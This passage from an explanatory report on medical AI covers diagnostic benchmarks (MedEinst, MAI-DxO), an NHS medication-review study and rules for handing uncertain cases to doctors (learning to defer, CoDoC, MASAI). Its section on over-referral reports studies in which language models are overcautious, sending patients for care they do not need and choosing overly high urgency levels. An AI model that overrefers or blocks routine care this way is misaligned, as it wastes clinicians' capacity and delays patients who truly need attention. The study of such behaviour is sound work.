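mARC's questions don't come in pairs like those in CORE-100, so a model could gain points just by asking for more information whenever it can. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, avoided this problem with 5,383 pairs of cases, in which changing a key finding changes the diagnosis.

In one pair of questions, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. A relative has had a collapsed lung. In the first version, the control, he has had one himself, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the second version, the trap, he has had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. Everything else is the same, including the family history, which is misleading in the second version.

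Chen and colleagues started with DDXPlus, a large collection of computer-generated patients, and had a language model turn their records into first-person accounts and replace the key findings. They kept a pair only if at least two of three other models agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians then checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96 percent.

The main measure is the bias trap rate, the share of pairs in which a model repeats its control diagnosis on the trap, counting only pairs whose control it diagnosed correctly.

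| Model | Control right | Both right | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Baichuan-M2, a medical model | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with ECR-Agent | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

Out of 100 pairs, GPT-5 got about 54 controls right. On the matching traps, it repeated the old diagnosis in 28, found the new one in 16 and gave some other wrong diagnosis in 10. Chen and colleagues' figures give little support to their view that stronger models are more easily trapped because they have learned the usual patterns better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower trap rate than GPT-5 but made more mistakes of other kinds, so after a correct control both got the trap right about 29 percent of the time.

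GPT-5's written reasoning gives some idea of why it failed. In about 35 percent of failures it never mentioned the key finding, in 43 percent it mentioned the finding but gave it too little weight, and in 22 percent it explained the finding away, as some of Klein's decision-makers had done with their clues.

The last row shows ECR-Agent, Chen and colleagues' own remedy. It makes a model list the patient's findings before settling on a diagnosis, look up evidence that distinguishes the likely diseases, and check which expected signs are missing. It doubled the share of pairs that Qwen3-32B got completely right. But the system had also practised on 853 similar cases with feedback from GPT-5, and without that practice the share was 19.9 percent. Having several copies of the model debate each case lowered accuracy, probably because the copies had the same tendencies and reinforced them.

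### Why the two tests disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as physicians on mARC, but it fell into more than 60 percent of the traps in MedEinst. Because the model is the same, the difference must come mainly from the tests.

The most important difference is that mARC has physicians' scores to compare the models with, and MedEinst does not. A model can miss a third of the questions on mARC and still match the physicians. On MedEinst, readers naturally compare the models with a perfect score, though doctors might do badly on it too.

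The evidence in MedEinst is also less decisive. An earlier clot in a vein doesn't rule out a collapsed lung the way a missing brain rules out a brain bleed. A young male smoker with a family history of collapsed lung is a fairly typical patient for the condition. A doctor who saw the man in the trap version would consider both conditions and order a chest X-ray, but MedEinst requires a single diagnosis without further tests. ECR-Agent reached the intended answer in this case partly by wrongly treating the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung.

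Chen and colleagues chose difficult cases, keeping only patients for whom the DDXPlus probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were within half a percentage point of each other. A good doctor could easily choose the rival, which may help explain why GPT-5 got barely half of even the controls right. Some of the failures therefore reflect how close the two diagnoses were rather than rigid habits.

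MedEinst is still evidence of a real weakness. For every pair, at least two of the three judging models agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Yet two of those judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often repeated the old diagnosis when they had to diagnose the cases themselves. Confirming a suggested diagnosis is easier than thinking of it, but the pattern resembles the car wash results, where models could recognise the decisive fact once someone drew attention to it.

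The way researchers mark answers can affect the results as much as the questions do. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models step by step on 29 written cases. The models' average accuracy was between 81 and 90 percent. But on questions about which diseases to consider at the start, they often failed more than 80 percent of the time, because any missing or extra disease counted as a failure. They did much better at naming the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues think that models settle on one answer too early, which would also make them easy to trap. However, the strict marking exaggerates the problem, and the researchers had left the models' optional reasoning settings off.

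### Very hard cases and Microsoft's study

Microsoft published much more impressive results in *Science* in October 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the company's system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1 percent with reference materials and 22 percent without them. In 325 emergency department cases, the system was correct 80.3 percent of the time and physicians 46.8 percent.

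*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. The system or physician first sees two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals only what the system or physician requests. MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors with different jobs. One of them, Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. This is a sensible precaution against the Einstellung effect.

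But most of the performance came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with only a short prompt got 78.9 percent of the hard cases right, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The five roles added about four percentage points and reduced the estimated cost of tests, but made no significant difference to accuracy on the emergency cases. They helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4 to nearly 69 percent.

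These results are strong evidence that language models can handle diseases most doctors rarely see. A generalist may never have met a patient with a particular rare disease, but a model's training data probably includes many descriptions of it. Those descriptions give the model a powerful fallback, close to what Lenat wanted from broad knowledge.

They are weaker evidence about cases like the patient without a brain. Kim and colleagues distinguish unusual content, such as a rare disease, from unusual reasoning, in which a familiar rule stops applying. A system does better on a journal's collection of puzzling cases if it expects something strange. Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds* notes that the 2025 version included no healthy or mildly ill patients, so nobody knew how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.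 The emergency cases in the newer study are more typical, but they also come only from patients ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

The simulation also leaves out some of the ways real cases go wrong. If someone orders a test that isn't in the file, the language model with the file invents a result consistent with the rest of the case. In a hospital, a result may contradict the rest because someone mislabelled the sample or put the blood pressure cuff on the wrong limb. Noticing such mistakes takes the kind of common sense that mARC was meant to test.

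Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records are wrong equally often, even a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on nearly a fifth of them. These errors would affect the system and the physicians alike, so they can't easily explain a gap of more than 30 points between them.

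On these figures, passing the system's hard cases to a generalist working alone would usually make the diagnosis worse. Hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft didn't test. Microsoft plans to have consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston use the system alongside their normal care, and to compare its conclusions with their doctors'.

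## A language model reviewing NHS patients' medicines

An exam question contains whatever its writer thinks the reader will need, but a real patient's record is longer and messier, and it leaves out much of what the patient's doctor knows. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model real records from the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's public health system, and worked out why it failed. The model had to go through everything a patient takes and look for prescriptions that could cause harm, as family doctors and pharmacists routinely do.

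### How the study worked

The researchers had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. An average record had about 1,000 entries, including diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays. The records did not include doctors' free-text notes.

The researchers chose three groups of 100 from a test set of 200,000 patients. Everyone in the first group had at least one of ten written warning signs of a prescribing error, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. The second group had none of these signs but resembled the first in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with a doctor. The third was a random selection of patients without warning signs, half of whom the model had flagged as needing a change. The researchers dropped 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277.

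The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, so the researchers could run it inside the secure system that held the records. The model had no drug reference to consult. For each patient, it had to list any problems, cite evidence from the record and propose a specific action. One experienced clinician then read the record alongside the model's answer, marked each problem right or wrong, noted any the model had missed and judged the proposed action.

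| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinician found a problem | 206 |
| Model flagged the patient | 206 |
| Model also got all the problems right | 121 |
| Model also proposed a fully correct action | 71 |
| Clinician found no problem | 71 |
| Model also found none | 59 |

The model flagged a problem in all 206 patients who had one, but its review was fully correct for only about a third of them. Including the 59 patients for whom it correctly flagged no problem, it was fully correct for 130 of 277, or 46.9 percent. Most of its other answers were partly right. It did worse with complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

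The perfect detection rate is implausible. The clinician, who could see the model's answers, found no problems in the patients it had passed. Yet when the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient, it flagged those patients 37 percent of the time. The clinician had agreed with the model's original verdicts for 95.7 percent of all patients. If two runs are each right that often, they can disagree about at most 8.6 percent of patients, but Normand and colleagues' figures imply that the runs disagreed about 12 percent. The most likely explanation is that the model's answers influenced the clinician.

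A second clinician might also have judged some patients differently. The clinician's judgments sometimes differed from written rules. Of 73 patients who met one of the eight warning signs that the researchers had programmed correctly, the clinician thought 22 didn't need the change suggested by that sign, though 20 of those 22 had some other problem.

### Contextual and factual failures

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

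| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | Pausing a specialist's drug without consulting the specialist |
| Not adapting a protocol to the patient | 49 | Treating an 80-year-old's acceptable blood pressure as too high |
| Misunderstanding how care is delivered | 30 | Mistaking two tablet strengths for a duplicate prescription |
| Unsafe sequence of steps | 23 | Stopping an antidepressant at once instead of tapering it |
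| Factual error | 25 | Believing that a heart drug is an opioid |

Only 25 failures, or 14 percent, were factual. For three patients, the model misidentified the heart drug Monomil XL, once as an opioid, once as a calcium channel blocker and once as containing the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. An automatic lookup would prevent such mistakes. But Normand and colleagues classify the other 153 failures, or 86 percent, as contextual, and conclude that the main obstacle is how models apply their knowledge, not how much they have.

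That six-to-one ratio depends on what counts as a fact. The researchers attribute the 30 failures about how care is delivered to "a gap in base knowledge", because few sources spell out British prescribing habits. In one of these failures, the model recommended replacing two perindopril tablets with a single 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist. Counting all 30 as missing knowledge would lower the ratio to about two to one. The researchers also didn't ask the model for the facts it had failed to apply, so for most failures we can't tell whether it lacked them.

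The duplicate prescriptions are an exception, because the model's instructions said that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose. One 56-year-old woman took ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, since no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablets. It had the relevant fact but didn't use it, much like the models that recommended walking to the car wash.

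The instructions caused some of the failures. To keep the model from simply telling everyone to see a doctor, they required a specific action and ruled out answers such as "Refer to specialist" on their own. The model also couldn't ask questions, although the right first step in 42 of the overconfidence failures and 12 of the unsafe sequences was to find out more. Those 54 cases are 30 percent of all the failures. A doctor working under the same rules might have made some of the same mistakes.

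The most dangerous recommendation concerned a 76-year-old woman with heart failure who was taking verapamil. The model correctly recognised that the drug is unsafe in heart failure and recommended stopping it immediately. But she was taking it to control her heart rate, so someone needed to consider a safer replacement first. The instructions included "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good answer, but for a different drug combination.

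That failure was the only one rated as potentially severe if someone followed the advice without checking it. About 48 percent of the failures would have done no harm, 44 percent mild harm and 7.5 percent moderate harm. Mistakes in reviews of long-term medicines are less likely to be disastrous than mistakes in emergency care, so these figures are weak evidence of how safe the model would be elsewhere.

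### Common sense, local practice or experience

One way to classify the missing knowledge is to ask who would spot the mistake and who might make it. If a person with no medical training would object after hearing the medical facts, the model lacked common sense. If a good doctor from another country might make the same mistake, it lacked knowledge of local practice. If a newly qualified British doctor might make the mistake, the model probably lacked experience.

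A 27-year-old woman with severe obesity was taking a contraceptive pill that the model judged less effective at her weight. It recommended that she stop the pill and then discuss alternatives. The clinician made the common-sense point that she would have no contraception in the meantime, which would increase her risk of pregnancy. Like MYCIN's advice on cholera, the plan had a sensible goal but didn't account for what would happen to the patient before she reached it.

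The second patient was a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, whose record listed no insulin. The model recommended starting insulin urgently. The clinician realised that she must already be getting it from a hospital, probably through a pump, and that her family doctor's list of medicines didn't include it. Someone without the local knowledge of where the NHS records insulin could still reason that people with type 1 diabetes can't live long without it, and that this woman was alive and monitoring her blood sugar, so she was surely getting it somewhere. Common sense could have made up for the missing professional knowledge, at least enough to prompt a phone call.

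The third patient was a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs, and the model recommended restarting all four. The clinician interpreted her stopping them as a reasonable decision to cut back treatment near the end of life. Common sense might suggest that she had stopped all four deliberately. But judging whether she was better off without them takes experience with frail patients, and preferably a conversation with her. The record didn't include her wishes, so the clinician was also inferring them.

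The remedy depends on which of the three kinds of knowledge is missing. A hospital can write down local practice, for instance by listing the drugs that don't appear in family doctors' records. Questions that require experience should go to a senior clinician. Almost anyone who reads the advice carefully can catch a lapse of common sense, including the patient, who would presumably ask what contraception to use in the meantime.

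But clinicians don't always catch bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians used a language model. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of visits, but reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the model also helped remove all the risk from the clinicians' original notes. In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the model's help was safe but didn't significantly reduce treatment failures.

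### Sending too many patients onward

A cautious system can avoid many of these mistakes by passing more patients to a doctor, but it can also pass on too many. In the NHS study, the model flagged 46 percent of patients who had no written warning sign. At that rate, it would flag nearly a million of the region's 2.1 million adults. The clinician agreed with 46 of the 51 flags checked in this group, so most may have been justified. But the NHS already lacks the staff to meet its targets for medication reviews.

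In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five language models whether the patients in written cases should manage at home, come in to see someone, or have a test or referral. The researchers measured two kinds of error, which they called harm, such as patients missing care they needed, and overburden, when patients were sent for care they didn't need. Most of the models caused more overburden than the physicians. Qwen2.5-32B caused less overburden than several of the other models when deciding who could stay at home, but it sometimes caused much more harm.

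The comparison favors the physicians because the correct answer to each case was the majority vote of three of them, including the physician being scored. On the original cases, physicians scored 90.5 percent and GPT-4o scored 91.7 percent. When the researchers removed the patient's gender from the text, they had new physicians read the cases but still scored answers against the original votes. The new physicians and GPT-4o both scored about 88 percent.

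Small changes in wording could lead the models to recommend more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and none of the five models recommended a test. When the researchers made the patient sound less certain, all five did. A cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. After a similar change, four models no longer recommended a visit or a test. The physicians' majority verdict stayed the same in both cases, so caution alone doesn't explain the models' changes.

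In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms, and simple arithmetic supports this. If missing an emergency is *m* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a system should refer anyone whose chance of having an emergency is above 1/(1 + *m*). If *m* is 999, the threshold is one in 1,000.

But this calculation leaves out the harm an unnecessary visit can do to other patients. Suppose a clinic has 50 appointments a day, and a system refers 40 people, five of whom have emergencies. The clinic can see them all. If a more cautious system refers 100 people, including the same five, and the clinic can't tell who is most urgent, then on average two or three of the emergencies will have to wait. Over-referral then causes the delays it was supposed to prevent, as happened when Waymo's cars all sent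 requests for help during the power cut.

### What newer models do

Both studies used models that are now old. Gourabathina and colleagues' most accurate model was GPT-4o, from 2024. Besides gpt-oss-120b, Normand and colleagues tested a smaller OpenAI model and two Google models, one trained for medicine, and all three did worse. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason didn't help. The researchers lost access to the records in November 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated their study with a newer model.

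Related tests suggest that newer models can still be overcautious. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested two earlier methods for judging urgency, using GPT-5.2 and 50 scenarios. The methods overestimated the urgency of 20 and 24 percent of the scenarios, and underestimated that of 10 and 18 percent. The paper's own system, which has the model follow external rules, overestimated none and underestimated one. The correct answers came from standard triage protocols, which probably favours a system that follows written rules.

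Models can also make both mistakes by choosing cautious, middling answers. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models conversations between nurses and patients a few turns at a time. The models tended to choose middle levels of urgency, which are too high for minor complaints and too low for emergencies. They picked up relevant details from later in the conversation, but the probability they gave to the correct level fell as the conversation went on.

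The best sign of progress comes from *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models assess reports of patient safety incidents. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally accurate, at 97.0 and 97.8 percent, so a hospital comparing them on accuracy alone would have missed how much they differed in escalating ambiguous cases. GPT-5.5 scored 66.5 on escalation, while GPT-5 scored 7.8 and gpt-oss-120b, the model from the NHS study, scored 6.2.

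## Medical imaging systems that pass uncertain cases to a doctor

Models that read medical images usually give a probability with each answer, such as a 3 percent chance of cancer. A hospital can use this number to decide which images a doctor has to read. Researchers have studied rules for such decisions since the 1950s, so the mathematics is well developed, and a Swedish trial has tested one such rule on more than 100,000 women. But none of these rules come from unfamiliar cases, where common sense matters most.

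### The price of declining to answer

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when to decline to answer in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and declining to answer has a fixed penalty c, such as the price of a doctor's time. If the model's most likely answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The model should therefore answer only if 1 − p is at most c, or equivalently, if p is at least 1 − c.

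*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. With two possible diagnoses, the model reports cancer if its probability is above 0.8, reports no cancer if it is below 0.2, and declines to decide in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. If c were more than 0.5, the model would never decline, because the more likely of two diagnoses always has a probability of at least 0.5.

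*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best possible trade-off only if the probabilities are right. When they contained errors, a separate threshold for each type of answer worked better in its tests on remote-sensing images. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, cites a broader result that thresholds on a model's confidence are generally not the best rule unless the model is the best possible.

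The rule also assigns the same penalty, c, to every case the model declines, regardless of which doctor receives it or how good that doctor is at cases of that kind.

### Comparing the model with the doctor

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed in *Predict Responsibly* that a model should take the doctor into account when deciding which cases to pass on, and called this learning to defer. They imagined a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

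Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the goal as a loss, a quantity that training should make as small as possible:

L = average of [ 1(h ≠ y) × (1 − r) + 1(m ≠ y) × r ]

Here y is the true diagnosis, h is the model's answer, m is the doctor's, and r is 1 if the system passes the case to the doctor and 0 if it doesn't. The term 1(h ≠ y) is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 otherwise, and 1(m ≠ y) does the same for the doctor. The loss is therefore the share of patients who end up with a wrong diagnosis, whoever made it. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule is to hand over a case when the doctor is at least as likely as the model to be right about it.

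The invented patients below show how this differs from Chow's rule with c = 0.2.

| Patient | Model's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a mole that the patient says has changed | 85% | 97% | Model answers | Doctor answers |
| B: a possible melanoma without pigment | 70% | 60% | Doctor answers | Model answers |
| C: an odd-looking mole | 70% | 90% | Doctor answers | Doctor answers |

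With 100 patients of each kind, Chow's rule would lead to 65 wrong diagnoses on average: 15 for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. Learning to defer would lead to 43. The doctor alone would make 53, so a hospital that used Chow's rule here would misdiagnose more patients than one with no model.

The calculation can also include the doctor's time by giving each consultation a weight, where a wrong diagnosis has a weight of 1. If a consultation has a weight of 0.15, the doctor's advantage of 12 percentage points for patient A no longer justifies it. If the doctor is never wrong, the system should hand over a case whenever 1 − p is more than the consultation's weight, which is Chow's rule again. Chow's rule is therefore a special case of learning to defer, in which the doctor is equally reliable on every patient.

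Training the model and the handover rule together can help further, because a simple model may not be able to learn every kind of case. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, there are two groups of patients, and the doctor makes no mistakes on the larger one. A simple model trained by itself on both groups will probably fail on both. If it is trained with the handover rule, it can leave the larger group to the doctor and learn the smaller one properly.

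*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for judging liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. A decision rule that chose between them reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74 to 92 percent.

To learn such a rule, a system needs examples of the doctor's judgement as well as the true diagnoses. Standard methods require an opinion from every available expert on every training case. With doctors this would be expensive, which is one of the main practical obstacles. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) matched the usual accuracy with less than 40 percent of these opinions, though it may not save as much with real doctors.

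### CoDoC

Researchers at Google and DeepMind built CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), the best-known medical system of this kind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, an early version of a paper that appeared in *Nature Medicine* the following year. Regulators often require a diagnostic model to stay exactly as they approved it, which prevents developers from training it together with the handover rule. CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to rely on its result and when to pass the case to a doctor.

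*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) lists three things CoDoC needs for each past case: the model's score from 0 to 1, the doctor's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC does not use the images. It estimates from these records how often the model and the doctors were right at each score. The following figures are invented.

| Model's score | Past cases | Model right | Doctors right | CoDoC's choice |
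|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 5,000 | 4,960 | 4,800 | Model |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 110 | 160 | Doctor |
| 0.9 to 1 | 60 | 54 | 48 | Model |

The real system also lets the hospital decide how much a missed cancer should count compared with a false alarm. It uses a smooth curve instead of fixed bands, which matters when there are few cancers to learn from. Many sets of cut-offs then fit the past cases equally well, and some will do badly on new ones. Smoothing picks out one set. It made almost no difference on large datasets, but on a small American one it beat a direct search for the best cut-offs.

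The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who reads | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
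| CoDoC with two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for more detection | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The detection rates look low partly because they include cancers that appeared up to three years after the mammogram, some of which nobody could have seen at the time. With two readers as the fallback, CoDoC matched normal practice on detection, gave fewer false alarms, and reduced the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

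The project's publicity slightly overstates these results. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25 percent fewer false alarms than with two readers, but the rates in their table fall from 3.9 to 3.1 percent of healthy women, a reduction of about 20 percent. Dvijotham and Cemgil also write that CoDoC achieved this without missing any true positives. It missed about 131 of the 414 cancers, compared with about 134 for the two readers, so they presumably mean that it missed no more than the readers did.

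Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than two readers, while using only 15 percent of that reader's time. By their figures, it would have given about 100 fewer false alarms than two readers but missed about 13 more cancers, which most women would probably not consider an improvement.

The tuberculosis test involved deciding which of 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, needed a laboratory test after a chest X-ray. The researchers combined radiologists' readings with five commercial programs. For three of the programs, CoDoC reduced false alarms at a similar detection rate, but a radiologist had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four patients. CoDoC didn't improve results for the two best programs.

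Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better handover rule could have helped those two programs. They let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and deliberately gave it an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases. Even then, handing cases over brought almost no improvement. The programs were much better than the radiologists overall, and their scores were no use for identifying the cases in which a radiologist would have done better. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a handover system.

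The radiologists may still have been useful in ways the test didn't measure. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that a radiologist looking for tuberculosis may notice other diseases on the X-ray, which the programs don't report. If a patient has a lung tumour but no tuberculosis, the program can correctly rule out tuberculosis with high confidence but won't report the tumour.

All of this research used old records. The doctors had read every case in the ordinary way, without knowing that a machine would later select some of their readings. The research didn't test how doctors would behave if they received only the cases a machine couldn't handle.

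### Screening trials

A German group had tried a similar idea slightly earlier. In its study of nearly 1.2 million old mammograms from eight screening sites, described in Ridley's *Radiologists and AI*, software handled the cases it classified with high confidence and referred the rest to radiologists. In a later study, PRAIM, German screening centres used the same company's software with real patients. The software marked mammograms it rated as clearly normal, and showed a warning when a radiologist was about to clear one it rated as highly suspicious. Among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it. But the radiologists chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed.

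The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning 105,934 women at random. In one half, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

| | Software and one or two readers | Two readers |
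|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent. The trial's most important result, reported in early 2026, concerns cancers found between screenings, because screening could find more cancers simply by detecting harmless ones. The 12 percent difference in these cancers could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that reducing the reading work didn't lead to many more missed cancers.

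The Swedish MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence than CoDoC has, but for a more cautious system. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in MASAI, so a person had a chance to notice if the software badly misjudged a strange image. CoDoC would let the model clear about two-thirds of women with no human reader.

The trial also provides little evidence about strange images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were odd enough to mislead the software completely, only about five women in the software group would have had one, too few to change any figure in the table.

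### Confidence far from the training data

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a model not to make a prediction. In an ambiguous case, the image looks like several known diagnoses, and more training examples might not help. In a novel case, the image is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because the disease is rare or the scanner is broken. A probability close to 50 percent is a reasonable sign of an ambiguous case, but a novel case can easily get a probability close to 100 percent.

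A very small model shows why. Suppose it judges whether a mole is malignant from its width alone, and that all the moles in its training data were between 2 and 10 millimetres wide. Training gives it this formula:

log-odds of cancer = width in millimetres − 6

The model gives a 6-millimetre mole a 50 percent chance of being malignant and an 8-millimetre one 88 percent. If someone photographs a 30-millimetre splash of brown paint, the log-odds of malignancy are 24, so the model puts the chance that the paint is harmless at about one in 26 billion. It is far more confident about the paint than about any mole it trained on, even though none of its training examples was even a third as large.

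Neural networks have many more inputs and can bend this line in many places. But in the most common kind, the line is made of straight pieces, and far enough from the training data, in almost any direction, it stops bending. From there, the log-odds usually keep rising or falling as they do in the example. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far a real image can be from the training data, but log-odds of 5 already mean more than 99 percent confidence. The probabilities of the diagnoses the model knows also have to add up to 100 percent, so it can't assign any probability to "this is paint". Lenat and Feigenbaum's imaginary program had the same problem when it diagnosed a rusty car with measles.

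CoDoC wouldn't catch the paint either, because it uses only the model's score and treats any two images with the same score alike, however strange one of them is. The score here is almost exactly 1, and in CoDoC's records the model does better than doctors on images with such scores.

CoDoC can adapt when a whole group of patients is different. Dvijotham and colleagues tried the British model on women at an American screening centre, where it did noticeably worse. After CoDoC had learned from local cases, the model and radiologists together did better than either alone, and a radiologist was needed for fewer than half of the mammograms. As few as 40 local cases were enough for some improvement. But the correct diagnosis had to be known in those cases, so this method can't help with the first patient of an unfamiliar kind.

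### Detecting unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector tests directly whether an image is unlike the training data. A common kind takes the network's internal description of the image, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and measures how far it is from the descriptions of the training images. If the distance is too great, the system passes the image to a doctor, however confident the model is. The paint would probably fail this test. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter can work in front of any existing model. But a filter with no access to the model's answers can't learn where the model tends to be wrong.

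Google's researchers tried passing uncertain cases to a doctor for rare skin conditions. In *Ask a Techspert* (Conroy, 2022), the engineer Abhijit Guha Roy explains that a program trained on cats and dogs can usually tell that a car doesn't belong. The difference between a rare skin disease and a common one may be much smaller, like that between a pick-up truck and other trucks. These subtle cases matter because rare diseases together affect a fair number of patients.

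Detectors also give false alarms, and because strange cases are rare, these can far outnumber the correct warnings. Suppose ten of a hospital's 10,000 images are strange, and its detector catches eight of them but also flags 5 percent of the ordinary ones. A doctor would have to look through about 500 ordinary images to find the eight strange ones, and might well stop taking the warnings seriously.

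A case can be dangerous even when it resembles the training data. A detector would probably not have flagged the pneumonia model's asthma patients or MYCIN's cholera patient, because nothing in their records looked unusual. It flags unusual images, such as those from a new scanner, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

Training a second model to recognise exceptional cases has a similar limit. Doku (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, mostly with data on films and shopping. A model trained to spot cases with unusually large errors had an AUC of 0.71 on its training data but only about 0.62 on later data, because the exceptions had changed. Confidence based on the number of past observations was a good guide when the difficulty was a lack of data, but when people's tastes had changed over time, it was no better than declining cases at random. Film ratings differ greatly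 from X-rays, but a hospital that changes its scanners or treatments could have the same problem, because it would have plenty of data but much of it would come from the old scanners or treatments.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction appeals to hospitals because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use it to decide which cases to hand over.

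The method needs a measure of how strange a case would be if it had a given diagnosis. One simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives that diagnosis. Suppose a hospital has 99 past images with known diagnoses and wants an error rate of 5 percent. For a new image, the system tries each possible diagnosis and counts how many of the 100 cases, including the new one, are at least as strange as the new image. If the diagnosis is cancer, 30 of the 100 are, so cancer remains possible. If the diagnosis is no cancer, only two are, which is less than 5 percent, so the system rules that out and reports cancer, the only diagnosis left.

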